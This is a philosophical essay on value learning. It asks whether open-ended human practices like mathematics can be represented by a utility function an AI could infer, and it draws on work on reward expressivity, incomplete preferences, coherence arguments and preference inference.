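The evidence from convergence is weaker than it first appears. Mathematicians train one another, read the same journals and attend the same talks, so their judgments are not independent in the way the thermometers are. Tao says that convergence may take time and happens only when a subject is healthy, so unless we can recognise a healthy subject without checking whether its values converge, no failure to converge could count as evidence against his claim. He says only that believing in the reality of mathematical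 objects helps people to do mathematics, which could be so whether or not the belief is true. Mathematicians plainly discover that theorems are true, but that is different from discovering how much a theorem is worth.

Agreement about which work is best would also leave many other comparisons unsettled. Mathematicians may all admire Descartes's link between algebra and geometry but have no common view on whether an elegant proof of a known result is worth more than a strong theorem with an ugly proof. The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction requires a ranking of these ordinary options as well as the great ones.

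Grietzer accepts the convergence but interprets it differently. He says that if one kind of good mathematics reliably promotes the others, this is what makes a concept of mathematical excellence possible at all. His account and Tao's therefore predict the same thing about the one history of mathematics we can observe. We could tell the two accounts apart if we could observe several histories. For the realist to be right, communities that developed separately would have to arrive at the same standards, including the same answers to ordinary comparisons, regardless of the order in which they made their discoveries.

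The critics would have to find two communities that started from the same standard and settled an open question differently, without either making a mistake it would recognise if it knew more. Language has such cases. American speakers often say "gotten" where British speakers say "got", and neither group has overlooked anything. Mathematics has no case as clear, because today's mathematicians form a single community that shares its results worldwide. Painting probably falls in between. The argument could therefore succeed for some practices but not others.

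A complete utility function must answer every question about a practice's standards, so the critics need to show only that some are open. A few open questions would matter little to a value learner if they were all like the plural of "mouse" (the computer device), because little depends on the answer. Gaps like the one that computers may have exposed in the concept of proof are more worrying, because whether mathematicians want certainty or understanding from a proof affects which problems they choose and what they teach their students.

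## Can a utility function represent an open-ended practice?

Defenders of value learning can answer the argument against a finished function by saying that, whatever a practice demands of people, anyone can use those demands to construct a utility function that fits the practice.

### A function for every policy

A policy is a rule that picks one act for every point in every possible history. Imagine a policy for doing mathematics well, which settles what problems to take up, which proofs to publish and which papers to accept. For any history h, let

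u(h) = 1 if every act in h is the one the policy would pick, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

Mathematicians who follow the policy are certain to score 1, the maximum, however their research turns out. Following the policy therefore maximises u. The construction does not depend on any facts about mathematics, so it also works for friendship or medicine. It works even when standards change, because the policy can depend on everything that has happened so far.

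Grietzer concedes all this in the notes to his essay in The Gradient. He says that anyone can rewrite a policy as a utility function, and that even the kind of deliberation he defends may count as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking function. He therefore defines the consequentialist he opposes more narrowly, as someone who judges an act with a utility function whose score for a whole history hardly depends on whether that act occurs in it, if everything else stays the same. The function u is at the opposite extreme, because changing one act in an otherwise perfect history drops the score from 1 to 0.

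The problem with the construction is that it can fit any behaviour. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah uses a version that awards a point for every step that matches what the agent does. He applies it to a robot that only twitches and to an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and both count as perfect maximisers of expected utility. Showing that mathematicians also count therefore tells us nothing about mathematics. Shah adds that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is more interesting when the outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time, but a utility function over snapshots can't capture everything people care about.

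The function u also can't guide anyone. Suppose an editor in 2000 is deciding whether to accept a computer-assisted proof. To find out which decision scores 1, she first has to find out which decision the policy picks, which is the question she started with. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, utility functions are useful in practice because people usually design them to be compact. A short formula such as w × elegance + (1 − w) × strength can rank papers that nobody has written yet, whereas u is as long as the policy it came from.

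The editor may also have no single policy to start from. If the standard of proof was still open when Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, mathematicians following one policy for doing mathematics well would have accepted it, while those following another would have held out for an argument a person could follow. Each policy has its own u. The two functions evaluate everything mathematicians had done until then in the same way but differ on what to do next. The construction shows that every way of continuing a practice has a utility function. The critics can accept this, but they deny that any one of these functions was already the right one.

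A defender might loosen the construction so that a history scores 1 whenever the practice permits every act in it. Accepting Hales's proof and rejecting it could then both score 1. But this makes the two continuations exactly equal in value, which is a definite claim that people who find the question open may not believe.

### Rewards that score one step at a time

Reinforcement learning systems rarely use functions over whole histories. Most use Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks these rewards can express. One example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it takes a different action in each state. No Markov reward makes both acceptable policies better than the others.

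We can turn the example into a small problem about editing. A journal publishes a spring issue and an autumn issue, and each leads with either an elegant proof or a strong theorem. The editors want variety over the year and don't mind which comes first. Whatever they choose, autumn follows spring and spring follows autumn, so every policy meets each season equally often. Let a and b be the total weights on spring and autumn rewards, after any discount for delay. The four policies then have these values:

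V(elegant, strong) = a·r(spring, elegant) + b·r(autumn, strong)

V(strong, elegant) = a·r(spring, strong) + b·r(autumn, elegant)

V(elegant, elegant) = a·r(spring, elegant) + b·r(autumn, elegant)

V(strong, strong) = a·r(spring, strong) + b·r(autumn, strong)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so the two varied policies have the same combined value as the two uniform ones. For both varied policies to beat both uniform ones, their combined value would have to be higher, so no choice of rewards can do what the editors want. For instance, if they give 1 point for elegance in spring and 1 for strength in autumn, with equal weights, one varied policy ranks first with 2 points per year and the other ranks last with 0.

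Abel and colleagues found more such cases when they generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. They checked 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which is a bad sign for practices that people can carry on well in very different ways. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward function expressing it in all of them. A reward that suits a practice today may therefore need replacing when conditions change, even if the task stays the same.

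*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general reason for such failures. Under a Markov reward, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is itself optimal. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then so is zigzagging between them, so no Markov reward can express the task "always go in the same direction". Much of what people value in a practice depends on this kind of consistency. Readers could be happy with a textbook that builds up its subject from geometry or with one that builds it up from algebra, but not with one that switches approach on every page.

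The remedy is to let the reward depend on past events. The editors' reward could then be higher when an issue leads with something different from the previous issue. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that two richer formalisms can rank the two varied policies above the rest: reward machines, which keep a limited record of past events, and temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of events.

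With unlimited memory, the problem disappears. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start with preferences over histories that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and reward each step by how much it changes the utility of the history so far. In the toy scoring scheme for mathematics, a paper gets 1 point plus half the points of every paper that builds on it. Suppose the literature consists of one paper and two that build on it, worth 4 points in all. A new paper earns what it adds to that total, which is 1 if it builds on nothing, 1.5 if it builds on the original, and 1.75 if it builds on one of the two successors. To give the right reward, the system has to know how all the papers build on one another, and Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent may be unable to compute rewards that require complete memory.

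They also identify exactly what preferences must be like for a reward to do without memory. The utility u of a step t followed by a history h must take the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), a number from 0 to 1, is a discount on everything after it. Now suppose a young mathematician could go into number theory or geometry, and that the two careers would be equally good. Before starting, she proves a lemma that is useful only in number theory. Since the careers had the same u(h), the formula says that they must still be equally good after the lemma, whatever r and γ are. But if good mathematics is partly a matter of building on earlier work, the career in number theory is now better. A designer can avoid the contradiction only by recording in each state which earlier results are available to build on.

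These results count against the reward functions in common use, but not against utility functions over histories. A designer can turn the first kind into the second by adding memory, but each addition makes the function harder to write down and compute. If nothing limits what the function can depend on, it can fit any policy, just as u can.

### Values that people cannot fully rank

Both kinds of function produce numbers, and any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that values don't always compare this way. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out her argument and applies it to AI. Someone is choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. She has tried both and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, adding whipped cream to the pie, which she thinks improves it, would make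 the pie the better choice. Yet she may still find neither the pie with cream nor the sorbet better. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. Chang calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

The same test works on our mathematician's choice between the elegant proof and the strong theorem. Suppose she judges neither better, then finds a slightly clearer way to present the elegant proof. If that doesn't settle the choice, she didn't consider the two equally good. The loosened version of u had the same problem. It gave every permitted continuation the same score, so the slightest extra merit in one of them should have broken the tie.

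A realist can reply that the mathematician doesn't know which paper is better. Chang answers that people have authority over how things taste to them, so someone who has sampled both desserts has nothing left to find out. This answer is convincing for desserts but weaker for mathematics, because mathematicians claim no such authority over the worth of a theorem and often discover years later that they underrated one. For a practice like theirs, the small-improvement test shows that practitioners' judgments are incomplete, but it can't show that the standard itself is incomplete.

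Parity also differs from the openness the critics have in mind, because two options could remain on a par forever in a practice whose standards never change. Chang does, however, describe something close to specification. She thinks that when a person's other reasons leave two options on a par, the person can commit to one of them and so gain a new reason to choose it. A mathematician who commits to elegance in this way isn't correcting an error about what she valued before.

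The obvious repair is to use several utility functions at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this sort, including interval-valued utilities and rewards with several components. Suppose the weight w on elegance may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and that one option counts as better only if it scores higher at every permitted weight. The elegant proof has an elegance of 1 and a strength of 0, and the strong theorem has the reverse. The theorem scores higher at w = 0.4, by 0.6 to 0.4, and the proof scores higher by the same margin at w = 0.6, so neither is better. Clearer presentation raises the proof's elegance to 1.1. The improved proof now scores higher than the original at every weight, but it is still not better than the theorem, which scores 0.6 to its 0.44 at w = 0.4. This is the pattern in Chang's argument. Specification would then mean narrowing the range, as when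 mathematicians come to agree that w is at least 0.5.

Several scores can also overcome the limits of a single Markov reward. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that rewards with more than one component can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. The journal's editors could separately count the issues led by elegant proofs and those led by strong theorems, and require at least one of each per year. Of the four policies, only the two varied ones meet this requirement.

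These repairs give the critics part of what they wanted, because a range of weights is no longer a utility function in the sense most value learners assume. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make a related complaint that would hold even if every ranking were complete. Going for a run is good for your health and bad for your comfort, but a single reward can represent only one respect in which an act is good or bad. Once a system has added everything up, it has lost the reasons on each side, which participants in a practice need when they argue about whether the weights should change.

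The repairs have their own weakness because they replace a precise weight with a precise range. If it's doubtful that mathematicians' standard fixes w at exactly 0.5, it's just as doubtful that the standard permits 0.4 and forbids 0.39. A designer can treat the range as a rough model, but as an exact description of an open standard, it still supplies answers that the practice doesn't contain.

### When convictions conflict

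People's convictions may also contradict one another in ways that rule out a complete ranking. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley takes his examples from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. He draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, whose simplest theorem we can illustrate with four worlds.

1. In the first world, a million people have superb lives, with a welfare of 100 each.
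2. In the second, the same people have 101 each, and there is also a huge group of others whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't seem to make things worse.
3. In the third, there are as many people as in the second, all with a welfare of 2. If the added group was large enough, this more equal world seems at least as good as the second.
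4. In the fourth, the same number of people have 3 each, which is clearly better than 2 each.

If we go up the list, the fourth world must be better than the first. But most people are also convinced that some population with superb lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose the first world has such a population. Then it is at least as good as the fourth. No complete and transitive ranking can respect all these convictions, so no utility function can either. Eckersley points out that learning the function from human feedback doesn't help, because the people giving the feedback have the same conflicting convictions.

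He proposes building the uncertainty into the objective. If the ranking may leave some comparisons open, it must leave open at least two in the cycle, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. If the AI instead assigns probabilities to complete rankings, each ranking violates at least one of the four convictions about these worlds. The convictions' chances of being violated therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one conviction has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. In general, this minimum is one divided by the number of comparisons in the cycle.

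Philosophers who defend complete rankings reply that if our convictions contradict each other, we have reason to give one of them up. Some, such as Michael Huemer, accept that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such choice into powerful systems while people disagree so much about it. But even if he is right, a correct ranking may still exist. The theorems also concern the welfare of populations. Eckersley suspects that similar results hold for other competing goods, such as freedom and knowledge, but he gives no cycle of this kind for mathematics or friendship. So far, his results show that a complete ranking can be impossible, but not that it is impossible for a practice like these.

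### Outcomes in concepts nobody has yet

If MacIntyre is right, no medieval painter could have ranked Rembrandt's portraits, and an AI may be in the same position. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, the old goal no longer clearly specifies what to do. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. In a practice, such crises are a normal result of doing well, since good participants produce new concepts.

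One reply is to define utility over complete physical histories of the world. Every future painting is some arrangement of matter, so a function over all arrangements covers paintings that nobody can describe yet. This shows that such a function can exist. But nobody can say what value it should give to an arrangement without first recognising what is good about the painting, which may require the missing concept. Like u, the function would record judgments that someone still has to make.

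In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski responds to the problem from within decision theory by rejecting the assumption that an agent's values must rest on a function over fully specified worlds. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to propositions it can already consider, such as "painting will flourish in three centuries' time". If a proposition can be true in two ways, its value must be the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. The agent can therefore care about the future of painting without listing every possible painting.

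The averaging rule also applies when someone learns a new concept. Suppose a medieval painter gives "painting will flourish" a value of 0.8. He then learns of the idea of a portrait that is both naturalistic and an icon, and thinks there is a 25% chance that painting, if it flourishes, will do so in this way. He might value that at 1. The other ways for painting to flourish must then average about 0.73, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.73 is roughly 0.8. He would be equally coherent if he valued flourishing through the new portraits at 0.2 and the other ways at 1, because this also averages 0.8.

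So this version of decision theory allows for new concepts and leaves the agent to judge their value. It keeps expected-utility reasoning and avoids de Blanc's problem, but it gives up the fixed function over outcomes, as the title of Demski's essay suggests. Demski's painter has coherent values before and after he learns of the new kind of portrait, and his earlier values did not have to determine his later ones.

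### Adding up excellence across worlds

Even people who share a practice and all its concepts may be unable to say how much of its excellence a world contains. Grietzer allows that philosophers can compare different futures for philosophy, for example by asking where a line of work might lead. He denies that this makes "aggregate philosophical excellence" a meaningful quantity that one could use to compare whole worlds. If Aristotle's achievements were the greatest in philosophy, should we fill the universe with separate communities designed to repeat the development of Greek philosophy? If not, is that because longer traditions count for disproportionately more, or because repeated content should count for less? Grietzer thinks that such questions have only arbitrary answers, and that a philosopher trying to do excellent work never needs to ask them.

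A numerical example supports him. Suppose philosophers agree that one tradition is worth 10 and another possible course for it is worth 8. Those judgments don't determine the value of a world with two independent traditions worth 10 each. That world is worth 20 if we add the traditions' values, but 10 if we take the average or count only the best one. All three rules give the same result when there is just one tradition, so philosophers could not choose between them by judging only the future of their own tradition.

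But there can be good reasons for an answer even when practitioners' usual judgments don't settle the question. Population ethicists face the same choice between totals and averages, and they find reasons for and against each. People also already face small versions of Grietzer's questions. A foundation might have to decide whether to fund another department in a thriving tradition or revive a tradition that has nearly died out. Its trustees would surely give reasons, and some reasons would be better than others.

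A defender of utility functions could also restrict the function to choices that arise within a practice, where the comparisons make sense. This is a reasonable fix for an AI that only referees papers. It doesn't help with ambitious value learning, because a sufficiently powerful AI could create new communities of philosophers, and its utility function would have to assign them a value.

### Does rationality require a complete ranking?

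Perhaps an agent with incomplete preferences is irrational, so an AI would have to fill the gaps whatever practitioners think. The usual support is a coherence argument, which is meant to show that such an agent can end up with something it likes less than what it could have had.

The mathematician, for example, plans to write up the elegant proof in its clearer form. A colleague suggests the strong theorem instead, and she agrees because she ranks neither above the other. Another colleague then suggests the elegant proof in its original, less clear form, and she agrees for the same reason. She has now exchanged the clearer version of a proof for a worse one, although neither exchange went against her preferences. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect she cares about and better in none.

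Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the widespread belief that theorems prove agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and completeness is one of its premises. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. The mathematician turned down the clear version of the proof when she switched to the theorem, so under this rule she can't accept the unclear version. She keeps the theorem, which is no worse than what she started with, and her ranking is as incomplete as before.

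The rule does make her treat the same pair of papers differently depending on her past choices, but remembering what one has given up isn't obviously irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who cite Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales among recent critics of the orthodox view, conclude that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. They seem to be right as far as dominated strategies are concerned. A defender of the orthodox view can still produce a function that fits the mathematician's behaviour, since any policy maximises some function over histories, but this function would not rank the elegant proof against the theorem on their merits.

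Defenders of coherence arguments have a better reply. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) responds to Shah that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, so long as it makes some kinds of behaviour more probable. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If something pushes the creature to become coherent, it will probably settle on a single exchange rate, such as twelve blue balls for a red one. It is much less likely to develop a preference for one peculiar sequence of trades.

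This is plausible, and it should worry anyone who wants an AI to respect an open-ended practice. Nothing in the creature's original attitude favored twelve over eleven or fourteen. An AI under similar pressure might settle on an exact exchange rate between elegance and strength because having one is convenient for a coherent agent, before mathematicians have decided whether there should be a rate at all.

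## Can the standards be inferred from what practitioners do and say?

Suppose a suitable utility function for mathematics exists, and an AI has a complete record of what mathematicians choose, write and tell one another. The AI still has to infer the function from that record. This would be hard even if the standards of mathematics never changed, because the AI would have to distinguish mathematicians' mistakes from their values.

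### Behaviour fits many pairs of values and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two components. A reward function R captures what she wants, and a planner p turns her wants into behaviour. All her skills, biases and lapses belong to the planner. Together they produce her policy π, so p(R) = π. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the AI knows π perfectly and can predict everything she will do. It only has to work out which R and p produced π.

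Every reward function passes this test, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π anyway. An AI that watches our mathematician write up elegant proofs could conclude that she wants nothing and produces them out of habit. It could also conclude that she wants exactly what she does at every step and never errs, or that she dislikes elegance and always picks what she likes least. The Boltzmann model also allows the last reading if β can be negative, since swapping her two utilities and changing β from 1 to −1 leaves every choice probability the same.

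When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Adding one short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Adding a few lines to a program for π produces each of the absurd pairs, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible pair from its mirror image, in which she has the opposite values and pursues them as badly as possible, because the two programs differ only by a couple of minus signs.

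The sensible pair is probably longer, since it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the sensible pair is longer as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support. They also concede that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a very short name, although the designer would need to know the pair already.

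They conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone wants and when she has made a mistake. In an open-ended practice, however, participants argue about these things. Some mathematicians doubted Hales's computer-assisted proof, for example, and an AI that had observed everything they did would still need an assumption about good mathematics to decide whether they had applied their standard correctly.

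### Feedback that may need reinterpreting

The AI could ask mathematicians which of their choices were mistakes. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski claims more generally that no kind of feedback can be fully trusted. Teachers make mistakes, instructions can be wrong and dictionaries contain misprints.

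Demski discusses two ways for a Bayesian learner to allow for unreliable feedback. Suppose an AI is 95% confident that mathematicians value elegance above strength, and a referee's report mildly supports this. In a Jeffrey update, the designer specifies the AI's new probability. If she specifies 80%, the supportive report makes the AI less confident. With virtual evidence, she specifies only how strongly the report supports the claim, for example that the report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The AI's odds then rise from 19 to 1 to 76 to 1, or nearly 99%, and contrary reports can lower them later.

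Both methods let the AI doubt what people tell it, but they don't let it reinterpret what people meant. Demski also claims that feedback must stay open to reinterpretation. For example, someone who says that she doesn't understand a proposal often means that she doesn't endorse it. An AI may also learn from labels that sort foods into fruit and vegetables, then decide that the distinction isn't useful. It should be able to drop the distinction without losing what it learned from the labels.

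Mathematics has harder cases. Suppose an AI has an old report in which a referee dismisses a computer-assisted argument as "not a proof". The referee may have meant that no human could check the argument, which was true and is worth knowing even though mathematicians now accept such proofs. The AI could lose that information if it discarded the remark as an error.

This kind of flexibility is hard to build. Designers normally train a system to minimize a fixed loss function, which measures how far its answers are from the right ones. If the system must also learn what people's feedback means, there is no fixed set of right answers to measure against.

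### Six choices and a wrong conclusion

The AI in the elegance example assumes that the mathematician's values are constant, so it can't reinterpret her earlier choices in this way. Suppose that after her three elegant proofs, practitioners revise their standard to favour strength, and she writes up three strong theorems. We give the AI a third hypothesis, N, on which both qualities matter equally and every choice is a coin toss. It starts with equal confidence in all three hypotheses and takes β = 1, as before.

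Under E, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.731³ × 0.269³, or about 0.0076. The probability is the same under S, because the same factors appear in the other order. Under N, it is 0.5⁶, or about 0.0156.

| Hypothesis | Chance of an elegant choice | Probability of all six choices | AI's confidence after three | AI's confidence after six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: elegance matters | 0.73 | 0.0076 | 73% | 25% |
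| S: strength matters | 0.27 | 0.0076 | 4% | 25% |
| N: neither matters more | 0.50 | 0.0156 | 23% | 51% |

The AI now favours the hypothesis that she is indifferent between the two kinds of paper, which was true in neither period. It gives even odds on which kind she will write next, although anyone who had noticed the change would bet on a strong theorem. If the AI were choosing which paper to write itself, it would value the two equally and write whichever took less effort.

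If she follows her standard more reliably, the AI becomes more confident in the wrong answer. With β = 3, she goes against her current standard only about one time in twenty, and the same six choices raise the AI's confidence in N to 99%. More data has a similar effect. If β is 1 but she makes thirty elegant choices followed by thirty strong ones, N becomes more than 1,300 times as probable as E. The AI is choosing the best of three bad hypotheses, and Bayes' rule gives it no way to detect that they are all bad. Because it assumes constant values, it never considers the hypothesis that her standard changes after the third choice, which would give the original six choices a probability of about 0.15, nearly ten times as high as N does.

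### The reasons behind a ranking

The AI would have learned more by asking the mathematician why she chose each paper. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, so a list of preferences leaves out the reasons we need to predict the next one. They call "preference" a thin concept because it covers only the ranking of one option above another. "Elegant" and "cruel" are thick evaluative concepts because they also describe. Someone who calls a proof elegant is praising it and saying something about what it is like.

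They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under each concept she cares about, works out how, if at all, those evaluations weigh against one another in the situation, and then decides. In the six choices, the mathematician's idea of elegance need not have changed. She may have found the early proofs just as elegant afterwards but given elegance less weight. An AI that modelled the stages separately could keep what it had learned about elegance and revise only the weight.

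A value learner would have to learn the practice's concepts, which can be complicated. For instance, to judge whether a paper is novel, one has to compare it with everything the field already knows. The same result can be novel in one decade and routine in the next, even though "novel" means the same thing in both. This helps the value learner, because a constant concept can account for some changes in practitioners' verdicts. The change in what mathematicians count as a proof is harder to explain this way, because the concept itself may have changed.

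De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, has a related complaint about putting all values on a single utility scale. The scale can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and that she values not having flu. It can't record that she values the vaccination because it helps her avoid flu. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes,

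where r(o) is what o is worth in itself. Its impact on another outcome is the difference that o makes, in the person's view, to the expected value from that outcome. If flu is worth −100 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, then being vaccinated is worth 6 to her. If she learned that she was immune to flu anyway, it would be worth nothing.

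This structure lets an AI infer values that nobody has displayed. For example, de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. Suppose our mathematician values elegant proofs because other people find them easy to build on. If new software made ugly proofs just as easy to build on, she would have less reason to insist on elegance. An AI could predict this if it knew her reason, but not if it knew only the weight w she gives to elegance.

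De Font-Reaulx's formula works best for causes and effects. But on Wiggins's distinction, an elegant proof may be part of good mathematics as well as a cause of more of it, and the formula gives us no way to work out what good mathematics consists of. He also defines a person's valuation as how she would judge an outcome if she encountered it. This definition is clear enough for scorpions, but a medieval painter's judgment of a Rembrandt could depend on how he had first learned to look at it.

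*The AI is the model*, a short essay on value learning, doubts that an AI could separate a person's values from the rest of what it knows. To understand that someone wants to go to the gym, the AI needs the concepts of a person, going somewhere and a gym. One could in principle convert all this into a utility function over world histories, but it would be far too large to build or use. When planning, the AI would have to keep consulting its whole model of human life. Good editors may be in a similar position, since they can judge a paper but can't write down a function that would do it for them.

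### Filling the gaps in a standard

No record covers every question about a practice, so the AI has to extrapolate. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, starts with a hopeful remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world". If truths support one another, an AI can infer the ones it lacks from the ones it has. In an example Queloz borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a noughts-and-crosses grid contains exactly one x, which is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. It follows that the x isn't in the right-hand column, even if nobody has said so. The same connections can expose errors, as when a detective finds that a witness's story doesn't fit the other facts.

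Queloz doubts that truths about values are so well connected. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which often conflict and cannot all be measured on a common scale. Honesty may give a referee a reason to call a colleague's paper dull while kindness gives her a reason not to, and she has made no mistake about either value, whereas if two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is wrong. In domains where values conflict like this, a conflict need not mean that the AI has made a mistake, and the verdicts it knows may not determine those it is missing.

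Queloz argues only that AI will struggle to the extent that a domain is unsystematic, so we have to ask how systematic the standards of a particular practice are. Tao observes that beauty, applications and technical power tend to lead mathematicians to the same work, which suggests that judgments about the best mathematics are quite systematic. We have less reason to expect this of judgments between two papers when one is more elegant and the other is stronger.

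Even if pluralism is true, conflicts between values may still have right answers. Queloz allows that people can have good reasons to put one value first in a particular situation, even without a general rule for doing so. An AI might then have to learn the answers case by case, which would take much more evidence, but there would still be answers to learn. The argument against a finished utility function requires the stronger claim that some questions have no answer yet.

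### Better assumptions and better listening

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about how people reason would let an AI infer the rest from data. According to *Learning Normativity*, Armstrong has repeatedly argued that Bayesian learners can overcome many safety problems if they start with the right prior information.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, resource rationality, under which people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Mistakes are then most likely where careful thought would have demanded a lot of these resources. The perverse mathematician who reliably identifies her favourite paper and then writes up the other becomes very improbable, because no shortage of time would explain her behaviour. Decisions that people make after longer thought also carry more weight. If the mathematician had chosen the elegant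 proofs in a hurry and the strong theorems after months of reflection, the AI would have a reason to favour S.

This answers the absurd pairs well, and better than simplicity does. But it helps mainly when the mathematician did not know a standard that already existed. If her long reflection made the standard more definite, the AI would wrongly classify her earlier choices as mistakes.

Demski worries about where the right prior would come from. An AI could learn it from people, but people don't fully endorse their own reactions. The designers would have to specify how the AI should correct for this. Or they could have it learn the correction too, but then they would have to specify how it should learn that. Demski thinks each step gains something but leaves another specification problem.

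A different reply is to treat what people say as an attempt to communicate. John Wentworth develops this idea in *Communication prior as alignment strategy*. Suppose a referee thinks that a paper has an elegant proof, a strong theorem or both. She can send one of three messages: "The proof is elegant", "The theorem is strong" or "Both are good". If she sends the message about the proof, its literal meaning leaves two possibilities, that only the proof is good or that both are. An AI that began with equal confidence in all three possibilities would give these two 50% each. But a referee who thought both were good would have said so. Wentworth's rule builds this in:

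P₁(X | "M") = P("M" maximises P₀(X | "M") | X) × P₀(X | "M") / Z

Here X is what the sender means, M is the message, P₀ is the guess based on the message's literal meaning, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The message "The proof is elegant" is the best choice for a referee who thinks only the proof is good, but not for one who thinks the theorem is good too. The AI therefore concludes that the referee has doubts about the theorem.

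Real people don't choose their words so carefully, and Wentworth accepts that the AI would need a good model of how they do choose them. He expects that if the model starts close enough to the truth, the AI can use what people say to correct it. It might even treat its own source code as a message and recognise a bug as something its programmers didn't intend. A commenter on the essay points out that if everything is revisable, an AI that starts too far from the truth has no fixed assumptions to rely on. Wentworth himself says the idea solves "basically none of the core problems" of alignment, since it still needs a good enough account of how to refer to human values at all.

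This approach partly supports Demski's demand for reinterpretable feedback, because it treats the meaning of a remark as something to infer. But it also assumes that the speaker has something definite in mind. If mathematicians have not settled how to weigh elegance against strength, a referee who praises a proof may have no view on that trade-off. The AI could allow for this by including "she has no settled view" among the possible meanings. It would then represent the question as open, but it would not have a complete utility function.

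### Can language models predict expert judgment?

Language models have weakened one argument against value learning, that thick concepts are too subtle for machines to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that these models often use evaluative adjectives in the right contexts, which they learned by imitating human text. The models didn't need a definition of a word like "elegant" to do this. Predicting what experts will admire is harder, and several recent experiments have tested whether models can do it.

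Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They built 720,341 pairs from papers published up to 2024, matched each pair by field and date, and gave the models only titles, abstracts and publication dates. They counted a test answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper when shown the pair in both orders. Their best model scored 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly above GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% without such training. On the mathematics pairs, their best model scored 89.7%.

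Its accuracy held for later work. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, it scored 83.1% overall and 86.5% in mathematics. Accuracy was less stable for models built on an older family of language models, and the largest of these fell from 81.5% to 73.9%. Part of that drop may be because the 2025 pairs were harder, since the same model without the training also did worse on them. In a test closer to expert judgment, the best model picked the submission with the higher review scores in 88.5% of 611 pairs from a machine-learning conference.

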